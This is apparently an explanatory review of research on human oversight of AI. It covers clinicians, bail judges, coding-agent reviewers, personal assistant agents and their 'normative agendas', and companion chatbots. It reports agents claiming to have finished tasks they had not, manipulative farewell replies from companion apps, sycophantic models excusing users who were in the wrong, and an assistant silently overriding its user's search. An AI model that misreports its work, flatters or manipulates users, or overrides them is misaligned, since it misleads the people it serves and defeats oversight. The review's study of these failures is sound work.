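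Newer tools cite sources that a doctor can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that draws on medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

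The sources helped when the assistant was right and misled the doctors when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, a doctor started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a doctor who was already leaning towards the wrong answer may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. But doctors cannot rely on citations to expose an error when the citations seem to support it.

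The study's counts also imply that the assistant alone was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, making it right 87.5% of the time. The doctors would have done better on average by accepting all of its answers, even though it ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the best model available by 2026.

### Does overriding the machine improve decisions?

In many American courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released over half of those it recommended detaining.

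It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by the strict ones would have behaved. They could then estimate how many defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did.

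At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode it no better than they would have at random.

The better judges had similar experience and politics to the rest but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They said they paid more attention to things the algorithm did not consider, such as mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and unrelated cases affected them more. In a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of someone arrested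 for a serious violent felony while on release. The better judges showed no such drop.

So most of these judges had the authority to override the algorithm but lacked the ability to do it well. To override an algorithm usefully, a supervisor has to understand what it leaves out and whether that matters in the case before her. But the result may not apply to every job. Bail judges in this city had one legal aim, which researchers could measure. A doctor or manager may override software for a good reason that the measured outcome does not capture.

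An algorithm's recommendation can also change how much responsibility a judge expects to bear. The economist Alex Albright compared judges' decisions with and without such recommendations. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge if the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, the algorithm weakens the other part of tracing, which requires someone to understand that others may legitimately blame her.

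An experiment by researchers at the European Commission and a Spanish university raises a similar worry about discrimination, one of the harms that Article 14 of the AI Act is supposed to reduce. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Although the researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair one.

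Neither group followed its AI very closely, although most people would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AIs still affected decisions. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

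The participants in this case knew about the system's fault, but it still affected their choices. Thirteen of them took part in interviews and workshops, where they described their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They seem to have understood the system better than their own responsibility for what they did with it.

### Checking the work of AI agents

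An AI agent gives its supervisor more to check and does much of its work unseen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the results, so they need to supervise the agents during the work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

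Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they dealt with the defect as on those where they missed it. But repairing a defect takes time too, so this does not prove that more time would have helped them catch the defects they missed.

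Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. If they did a task with correct code in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Eleven cases is a very small sample, but if the pattern holds, supervisors of more reliable agents will get fewer reminders to look closely. The high confidence is also a problem for tracing, because a supervisor who wrongly believes she understands what an agent has done has no reason to find out more.

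A better display might help human supervisors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's usual display lists and summarises its steps, and in later tests people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The researchers say this kind of display creates "an illusion of accountability".

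They then built a display that sets out what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to be meaningful in such a small study. People who missed an error with the new display were also more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display.

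These results raise a difficulty for Baum and colleagues' proposal that the user write instructions in advance and inspect the agent's record afterwards. They have a good reason for proposing this, since monitoring is the part of a supervisor's job that people find hardest to keep up. But inspecting a record is also difficult, and a user who misses an error there will not know that she needs to change her instructions. Baum and colleagues themselves list failed inspection as one way their approach can go wrong.

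There is less evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and much of the other writing is theoretical. In a real company, a colleague or a later test might catch what one supervisor misses, but supervisors also have deadlines and may do the same checks for months. The bail study's results are not reassuring, and they are especially valuable because the decisions were real.

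### Is it still worth requiring human oversight?

Ben Green (2021) argues from the evidence on government algorithms that if people cannot do what oversight rules expect of them, the rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. He would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public should then review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

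Under Green's proposal, the responsible person is higher up in the organisation. An official who has to defend an algorithm in public has a strong incentive to learn what it can do, and knows that people may blame her if it goes wrong. She fits the tracing condition better than a junior employee who approves the algorithm's outputs. But a public review cannot correct a mistake about one defendant or applicant, so someone must still be able to look at individual cases.

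Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective human overseer needs enough causal power, suitable access to knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Employers can influence all four by giving overseers the authority to stop the system, training them and improving their displays, leaving them enough time and rest, and not rewarding them for approving everything.

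This list is a better guide for an employer than the tracing condition, which an exhausted supervisor with no power to stop a machine could still meet by understanding the machine and knowing that people may blame her. The list also helps explain the studies. Most of the bail judges had the power to change decisions but did not use the available knowledge well. The professionals choosing applicants knew about the AI's bias but put their employer's interests first.

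It is less clear how much employers can improve oversight. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may have helped, but practice with the tasks might also explain the improvement. Experience only partly protected radiologists, and the new display for the browser agent mainly made people faster. None of these studies tested the combination of training, more time, greater authority and a better display.

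Sterz and colleagues' conditions are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. An agency could use the conditions to design its oversight, then plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many its supervisors catch. If they catch only two in five, as in the coding study, the agency should not use their presence to justify adopting a system that would otherwise be too risky.

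## Can a user have meaningful control over a personal AI assistant?

An employer can train the people who supervise its AI systems, give them time and test them with planted errors. A person who uses an AI assistant for her own affairs supervises it alone, often while busy with something else. But because the assistant is supposed to serve her, she can often tell better than anyone else whether it has done what she wanted, which is an advantage the judges and radiologists don't have.

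### What assistants could do by late 2026

OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026. *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "always-on agents" that can work on their own. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them from Pro to Plus subscribers on 2 December. Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and Plus users in the United States can buy things inside ChatGPT if they approve the purchase.

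*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma et al., 2026) describes several competing products. Meta's Muse pursues a user's goals through her apps and a browser, and asks permission before actions such as sending a message or buying something. Cue's makers envisage agents with their own email address, phone, computer and wallet, within limits that the user sets. Usually, the agent handles small matters by itself and consults the user about bigger ones.

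Supervising an agent takes time, and Wu and colleagues propose a score that counts this as a cost:

AOI = *U* − λ*P*

Here *U* is the net value of what the agent delivers, on a scale from −1 to 1. *P* is the burden of overseeing the agent, relative to a person doing the task without the agent, and λ is the weight given to that burden. If *U* is 0.6, λ is 0.4 and *P* is 0.5, the agent scores 0.4. If it then interrupts its user half as often and delivers the same results, it scores 0.5.

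This makes sense for chores, but it treats all oversight as a burden. Someone who likes planning her own holidays would not count the hours she spends on it as a burden. The score also depends on measuring *U* correctly. If users check less and so miss more errors, a measure based on their satisfaction could go up while the results get worse.

Before these products existed, Milano and Nyholm (2024), in *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf*, doubted that such assistants are feasible given basic ethical and legal requirements. They argued that it is unclear who is liable for what an assistant does, and whether users can transfer some of their powers as agents to it. For example, if an assistant accepts a contract that its user has never read, it is unclear whether she has agreed to it. The products of 2026 largely avoid this question by asking the user to approve purchases, so that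 she still makes the decision, but it will return if companies drop the approvals.

### The four properties, restated for one user

Kuilman and colleagues ask whether the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and others proposed for controllable systems could serve as design requirements for assistants. They restate each property with a single user in mind.

| Original property | For a personal assistant |
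|---|---|
| The AI stays inside a moral operational design domain | The user knows what the assistant should do and what it must not do |
| People and AI have compatible representations of the situation | The user can understand the assistant's course of action and ask about it |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The user, or someone else, can observe the assistant's decisions and intervene |
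| The AI's actions link back to people aware of their responsibility | The user knows where the assistant's course is leading and what the consequences will be |

The restated version places heavy demands on the user. The original first property requires the AI to stay within its limits, but the restated one requires only that the user know them. The last property was meant to help others find the responsible person, and is now something else the user must keep track of.

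A user who met all four requirements for every task might lose much of the benefit of having an assistant. Kuilman and colleagues compare a personal AI assistant to a human one, who is valuable partly because she takes worries off her employer's mind. If she books the wrong tickets and needs constant checking, she creates more work than she saves.

### Who sets the limits?

Engineers drawing up a moral operational design domain for an automated car can start from the road and the traffic laws. But a personal assistant might order a birthday present and negotiate its user's salary on the same day, and it isn't clear who should decide what it may do in each case.

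Kuilman and colleagues illustrate the problem with assistants that negotiate. An assistant that tries to get as much as it can for its user may harm her, for instance by accepting a well-paid job with no long-term prospects. It may also harm other people. Suppose two users each send an assistant to agree the terms of a contract, and that these invented scores show how well each user does:

| | Their assistant is considerate | Their assistant is greedy |
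|---|---|---|
| **Your assistant is considerate** | You 6, they 6 | You 2, they 8 |
| **Your assistant is greedy** | You 8, they 2 | You 3, they 3 |

Whatever the other person does, you get more with a greedy assistant (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 2). The same is true for them. But if you both choose greedy assistants, you get 3 each when you could have had 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each user fully controls her own assistant, and this control leads to the bad result.

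A company or a legislature could forbid greedy assistants. Kuilman and colleagues worry that this would make assistants less useful and let users excuse anything objectionable their assistants did by saying it was for the greater good. The worry about usefulness seems overstated if the rule applies to everyone, because both users in the table would be better off under it and could reasonably vote for a limit that neither would adopt alone. The worry about excuses is more serious, because a user who did not choose the limit has less reason to feel responsible for its consequences.

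The more an assistant is allowed to do, the more its user stands to lose. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) observes that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machine will take control from them. Kuilman and colleagues think assistants fit this pattern, because the user gives up direct control for convenience and may end up with no control.

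The paradox is easier to understand if we separate control over the steps from control over the result. A traveller whose assistant books her flights no longer decides which websites to search, but she may be more likely to get the cheap morning flight she wanted. That is a good trade as long as she can step in when something goes wrong. Kuilman and colleagues point out that others may be able to step in too, because an assistant that handles all of a person's affairs is an attractive target for hackers and for companies that want to make money from her. Each task she hands over therefore gives her more control over results while things go well, but also increases the control an intruder could gain.

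### What the user wants now, or what she would want if she knew more

Even an assistant with clear limits needs some idea of what its user wants. Kuilman and colleagues distinguish between an assistant that copies the user's current desires, sometimes called a digital twin, and one that works from an idealised version of them. What someone "really" wants could mean what her past choices reveal, what she says she wants, or what she would want if she were rational and well informed.

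An assistant that copies the user's preferences is easier for her to understand, because she can usually recognise her own wishes in what it does. But it may keep her in bad habits and may not detect changes in her preferences. An idealised assistant might get better results by considering more information over a longer period, but its choices will sometimes puzzle her, because it acts on what she would think if she knew more.

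The designer could then let her question the assistant until she understands, which takes time and defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant. Or the designer could accept that she will not always understand, which makes it harder for her to intervene. She might let a mistake through because she assumes the assistant knows better. The doctors who accepted wrong answers from an assistant that cited medical sources may have done something similar, despite being experts in the subject.

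Wu and colleagues favour assistants that learn a lasting model of the user, including her values and how she makes trade-offs. In their example, a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The assistant looks for a later departure, and if neither commitment can move, it asks her what to do. This is a good compromise because, although the assistant relies on a promise she may not be thinking of, she can easily see why it did so and makes the difficult choice herself. It works because the promise was explicit. An assistant that had only inferred from her emails that she cares about her child's school would have weaker grounds for doing the same.

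### Under control, but whose?

An assistant could serve a small group, or try to do what is best for everyone, instead of working only for its user. Kuilman and colleagues imagine one that leaves flights out of a travel search because other people's interests outweigh the user's wish to arrive quickly. They conclude that such an assistant "might be under meaningful control, but perhaps not under our own".

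This is their most important finding, and it follows from the two conditions. If the assistant leaves out the flights because of the pollution they cause, it can still meet both conditions, as long as someone at the company that makes it understands it and accepts responsibility for this policy. But the user cannot get the search she asked for, and may not know that anything is missing.

The same thing can happen in a self-driving car that stops at an accident against its passenger's wishes. It matters more for assistants, because people get a personal assistant so that it will act for them. For a weapon, the main question is whether anybody can be held responsible for a death, and which officer that is matters less. A company can therefore show that its assistant is under meaningful human control without showing that its customers control it.

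Giving the user control of her own would require stronger versions of both conditions. In matters that are mainly her business, the assistant would have to respond to her reasons and tell her when it sets them aside for someone else's. The user, not just an engineer, would have to be able to understand what the assistant does and why others might hold her responsible for it.

A user who wants an assistant that does exactly as she says would have to accept some of the blame for what it does. Kuilman and colleagues suggest that the more an assistant is shaped by and for one user, the more she is at fault for what it does, while the designer is more responsible for the faults of an impersonal assistant.

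No single standard would give all users the same amount of control. An explanation that is clear to one person may mean nothing to another, who will then be less able to intervene. Someone who refuses to share her data for religious or other reasons may get an assistant that represents her badly. Kuilman and colleagues warn that a general standard could reduce some people's control. They also ask, but do not answer, whether meaningful human control can help people who feel pressured into using an assistant at all.

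Some thought in 2025 that companies had said too little about their assistants for anyone to write proper design requirements. Companies have since built and sold such assistants. A rule that the user must approve purchases at least partly answers the question of how to limit what an assistant may do, but it doesn't settle whose reasons should count when the assistant searches for travel.

In his dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) argues that the tracing condition needs norms about who ought to be responsible, as well as facts about who caused a problem and what they knew, because designers cannot foresee everything that users will do with their products. Baum and colleagues offer such a norm for AI agents. On their view, a person who deploys an agent has a duty as part of her role to guard against certain harms, and she must answer for harms of that kind.

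### Instructions instead of approvals

Their main example is the research group head's agent, which they call the secretary agent. If she had to approve thirty items an hour, at half a minute each, approvals would take a quarter of her working day, and she would probably stop reading the items properly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests may start to approve them without really checking, and suggests deliberately making approval slightly harder.

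Baum and colleagues look for a better method in older research on automation. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, so Baum and colleagues shift most of the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching before the agent acts and learning afterwards.

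Managers already supervise people this way. They set goals and limits, let their staff do the work, and judge the results. But a human secretary learns a lot from working in the office, and her manager can ask whether she understands why something matters. An AI agent can also answer that question, often very well, but it may not act accordingly. Its user therefore has to write down much that a human secretary would already know.

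Baum and colleagues call what she writes a "normative agenda". The group head's might begin like this:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and arrange meetings.
- **Limits:** never accept an invitation to speak without asking.
- **Considerations:** keep unpublished work confidential, and stay on good terms with collaborators.
- **Reasons to hand a matter back:** the sender is upset, or the request is unlike anything before.

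The agenda should state reasons as well as rules, because most rules have exceptions. For example, an agent that normally turns down unsolicited requests from journalists should make an exception for an old collaborator who is writing an article. Nobody can list every exception in advance, but an agent given the reason for a rule is more likely to recognise them.

The user does not have to get the agenda right the first time. She writes a version (specification), the agent works under it (runtime), and she reads the record and revises the agenda (inspection). She can test a draft on simulated cases before the agent uses it. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral, since each round should leave her with a better agenda than the last. She might do some inspections every day and others only when something changes, such as her job.

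This process also helps with the choice between following a user's current desires and following her idealised ones. The agent follows what she has told it, so she can understand what it does. If she would want something different on reflection, she finds this out herself by reading the record, so the agent does not have to guess.

### A week with the secretary agent

The example of the students, with invented numbers, shows how this is supposed to work. The group head sets aside four half-hour slots a day for meetings, and her agent fills them in the order people ask. Collaborators, journalists and administrators ask a week ahead, while students ask the day before.

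| Day | Others who asked | Others who got a slot | Students who asked | Students who got a slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Friday | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Week** | **20** | **18** | **12** | **2** |

The agent turned down 12 of 32 requests, refusing 83% of the students but only 10% of the others. It had the same good reason each time, that no slots were left, so the group head would probably have approved each refusal if she had reviewed it as it came up. The total would not have alerted her either, because a refusal rate of about 38% is what one might expect of a busy person's diary. But she is committed to her students, and would reject the pattern as soon as she saw it.

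She had not mentioned students in the agenda because it had not occurred to her that she needed to. Baum and colleagues think one of the main uses of inspection is to reveal such unstated commitments. Another is to find cases where the agenda did not settle what to do and the agent had to choose. Inspection also lets other people object. A student who could not get an appointment may notice the problem before the group head does.

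What she should write instead is less obvious. If the agent had kept one slot a day for students, it would have fit in 5 students and 15 others. With two slots a day, it would have fit in 9 students but only 10 others, and one slot on Friday would have gone unused. She can't tell from the record which of these is best. She has to decide how much her students' time with her matters compared with everyone else's, and she may not be sure.

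She could also tell the agent to alert her whenever it has refused more than half the requests from any group of people. That instruction would have alerted her to the problem with the students on Monday. But she can only write it once she has thought of students as a group worth watching. A different problem, such as the agent refusing people who write in poor English, might go unnoticed for months.

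Baum and colleagues say the software must meet three requirements for this to work. It must represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. Its records must let a person see patterns across many actions, so here they must show who asked as well as what the agent replied. When she changes the agenda, the agent's behaviour must change soon enough for the next inspection to show whether the change worked.

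### Who has to answer?

Suppose one of the refused students misses a deadline because she could not get advice. Baum and colleagues hold that the group head must answer to her for this even if the head did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, a notion that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed in earlier work. Like some legal offences, it is "strict" because it does not depend on fault.

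Having to answer for something is different from being to blame for it. The group head might justify the refusals by showing that the other meetings were more urgent. Or she might admit that the agenda was inadequate but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem in the first week. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If she sees the record on Friday and changes nothing, that excuse no longer holds, and she has no good answer for the students who cannot get a slot the following week.

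The student is entitled to an answer because the group head's role includes looking after her. She keeps this right even if nobody can work out why the agent acted as it did. A stranger with no stake in the group's work would not have the same right.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to the strict part. He argues that a person can be answerable for an action only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. If an agent leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, its user had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the user had an earlier opportunity, because she knew that leaks were possible and could take precautions, and that taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak.

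The reply works if the user could foresee the general kind of harm but not the details. It is less convincing for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, since there would have been no precautions to consider. Baum and colleagues limit her answerability to harms that her role requires her to guard against. This excludes some of these cases, but how many depends on how broadly we describe her role.

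The company that provides the agent may have to answer as well, depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was incomplete | She never mentioned students | The user |
| Nobody read the record | She skipped her weekly inspection | The user |
| The software could not use the agenda | It ignored the exceptions she wrote | The provider |
| The agent did not follow the agenda | It gave away a slot reserved for students | The provider |
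| Nobody was at fault | A draft leaked in a way no one could foresee | The user, without blame |

The user and the provider may both have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues say that more responsibility for one person does not mean less for another. Each can owe the student a full account, and her practical problem is whom to ask first.

If this is right, someone always owes an explanation, which closes the responsibility gap in one sense but provides less than the tracing condition was meant to. A user may owe an explanation she cannot give because she does not understand the agent well enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where people without real control are put in place mainly to absorb liability. Baum and colleagues separate answering from blame, which protects the user to some extent. But a company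 could still refer every complaint to her on the grounds that she wrote the agenda.

### Real oversight or a show of it?

Baum and colleagues consider several objections to their proposal. The most immediate is that it could create an illusion of control. Agendas and inspection records look like oversight even if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. An organisation could produce them to satisfy a regulator and carry on as before, which Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre".

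They reply that their requirements make the pretence easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons is different from a checklist, and someone who has looked for patterns in the record can say what she found. Someone who only pretends to exercise control is also still accountable. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion. Their reply is also stronger for organisations than for private users, because a regulator or a court may ask a company for its records. Nobody is likely to check whether a private user reads her assistant's log, and she may herself be under the illusion.

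Another objection concerns moral luck, the problem that people seem to deserve more or less blame because of things they could not control. Two group heads might write the same agenda with the same care, but the students in the first group happen to ask early and all get appointments, while those in the second ask late and hardly any do. It seems unfair to blame only the second group head.

Baum and colleagues reply that both of them are answerable for how their agents treat students, however things turn out. Luck affects only whether the second can justify or excuse what happened, and she has an excuse if she could not have foreseen the problem. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This is a fair reply for a group head, who applied for her job and is paid for it, but it is harder to say what role someone takes on when she installs an assistant on her phone.

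The most serious difficulty is probably the amount of work involved. The user has to keep reading records and revising her instructions as long as she has the agent, and Baum and colleagues accept that a person without support will fail at this even if the software is well designed. They want better tools, and institutions that give people the time. They also note that an employer's or a funder's rules may determine part of what she writes, so the agenda may not be entirely hers.

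They are also cautious about the software. They cite a test of deployed agents in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would make inspecting the record worthless. They argue that people should not deploy agents for high-risk uses until those agents can meet the three requirements. Managing a private user's calendar is not usually a high-risk use, so the proposal seems worth trying there now, with a short agenda and a weekly check of whom the assistant has turned away.

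## Do assistants steer their users and make them dependent?

When a user writes instructions for her assistant and revises them after reading its record, she relies on her own judgement about what she wants, which the assistant may be influencing. It may present some options more attractively than others, or agree with her when she is in the wrong. After a year of its help, she may also have forgotten how to manage without it.

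### How software steers people

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, model a program whose reward depends on what its user does. Their main example is a recommender system that earns a reward for every click. For each action *a* it could take, such as showing a particular video, the program estimates how likely each outcome *s* is and how much reward U it would bring. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward:

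EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Real systems often skip this calculation and learn rules of thumb by trial and error, but still end up doing whatever earns the most reward. If the program earns its reward only when the user gets what she wants, the two are cooperating. Designers often treat clicks as a measure of how useful the program is to her, but people also click on things that are no use to them.

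Burr and colleagues describe several ways for the program to increase its reward:

- **Coercion:** it removes options or attaches conditions to them, for example with an advert that the user cannot skip.
- **Deception:** it misleads her about what an option will give her, as a clickbait headline does.
- **Trading:** it offers something that benefits them both, such as an article she is glad to have read.
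- **Nudging:** it uses a predictable bias or habit to make one choice more likely, without lying to her or changing her incentives.

A nudge can be good for the user, for instance if it gets her to exercise. Manipulation is harder to classify. Philosophers roughly agree that it makes people act against their own values and reasons, but Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) note in *Autonomy by Design* that some accounts stress the manipulator's intentions and others stress carelessness. Accounts that stress carelessness suit software better, because a program can come to use guilt to keep people online without anyone having intended it.

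Dependence is a lasting change in the user, and it can develop even if nobody steers her. Burr and colleagues discuss such changes as "second-order effects", in which long use alters what a person believes or wants. An assistant that books a holiday satisfies a need, and the interaction ends. A stream of rewarding content can make the user want more of it, which trains the program to supply more. The program has only her behaviour to learn from, so it cannot distinguish her needs from her weaknesses. Burr and colleagues cite one dataset in which people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% of users regretted using it.

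Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that the effects of nudging people through wording and presentation are hard to find and can fade with experience. He also cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Yet he fears that large-scale nudging by AI could lead to a kind of "soft totalitarianism". This fear makes sense only if AI makes nudges much stronger. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has suggested how it might, since software can learn from a person's past choices and keep adjusting what it shows them. Yeung calls this "hypernudging". Whether it works has to be tested, and most of the recent experiments concern cruder methods.

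### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of them, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

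The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each app and announce after four exchanges that it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to this announcement were manipulative by the researchers' standard, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Apps can evidently avoid such replies, but one app is not enough to show that its business model made the difference.

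They then had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep talking.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
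| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

A program rewarded for these seconds, as in Burr and colleagues' model, would choose the hint every time. The hint is a nudge, whereas the plea ("I exist solely for you") is also deceptive. Curiosity explained the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that all five manipulative replies produced. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

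The participants were paid and had been told to say goodbye to a chatbot they had just met, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone who has talked to the same companion for a year would react. The tactics can also hurt the company, since in a final experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A program trained on rewards measured over months might therefore learn to use hints rather than pleas to keep users from leaving.

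### Flattery

Users may find it harder to notice a chatbot that agrees with them too easily, which researchers call sycophancy, than one that begs them to stay. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

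Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being the person at fault, and read either a flattering or a critical reply from an AI. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. Everyone then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

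| Effect of flattery | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought themselves in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects in the second experiment were smaller but still substantial for one short conversation. One reason may be that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often. Nevertheless, people in both experiments rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

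It is less clear that flattery distorted anyone's judgement of their own conflict. Nobody heard the other side of these quarrels, so some participants may have been in the right. Both groups also talked to an AI, so part of the difference between them may come from the unflattering AI making people doubt themselves. The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong, because the experiments measured only whether people wanted to use the assistant again, not whether they were unable to stop.

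### Four weeks with a chatbot

Measuring dependence takes longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

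Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and those with personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own. These results do not fit the simple claim that a warmer chatbot makes people more dependent, but the differences are small and the comparison is imperfect. The type of chatbot also affected how long people used it, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

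People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so something else could explain the link. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Across all participants, loneliness fell very slightly over the month and so did time with other people, but the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

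*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who already used companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users did have smaller social networks, which could be a cause or a result of their use. De Freitas and colleagues mention earlier research, some of it their own, in which companions relieved loneliness because people felt heard.

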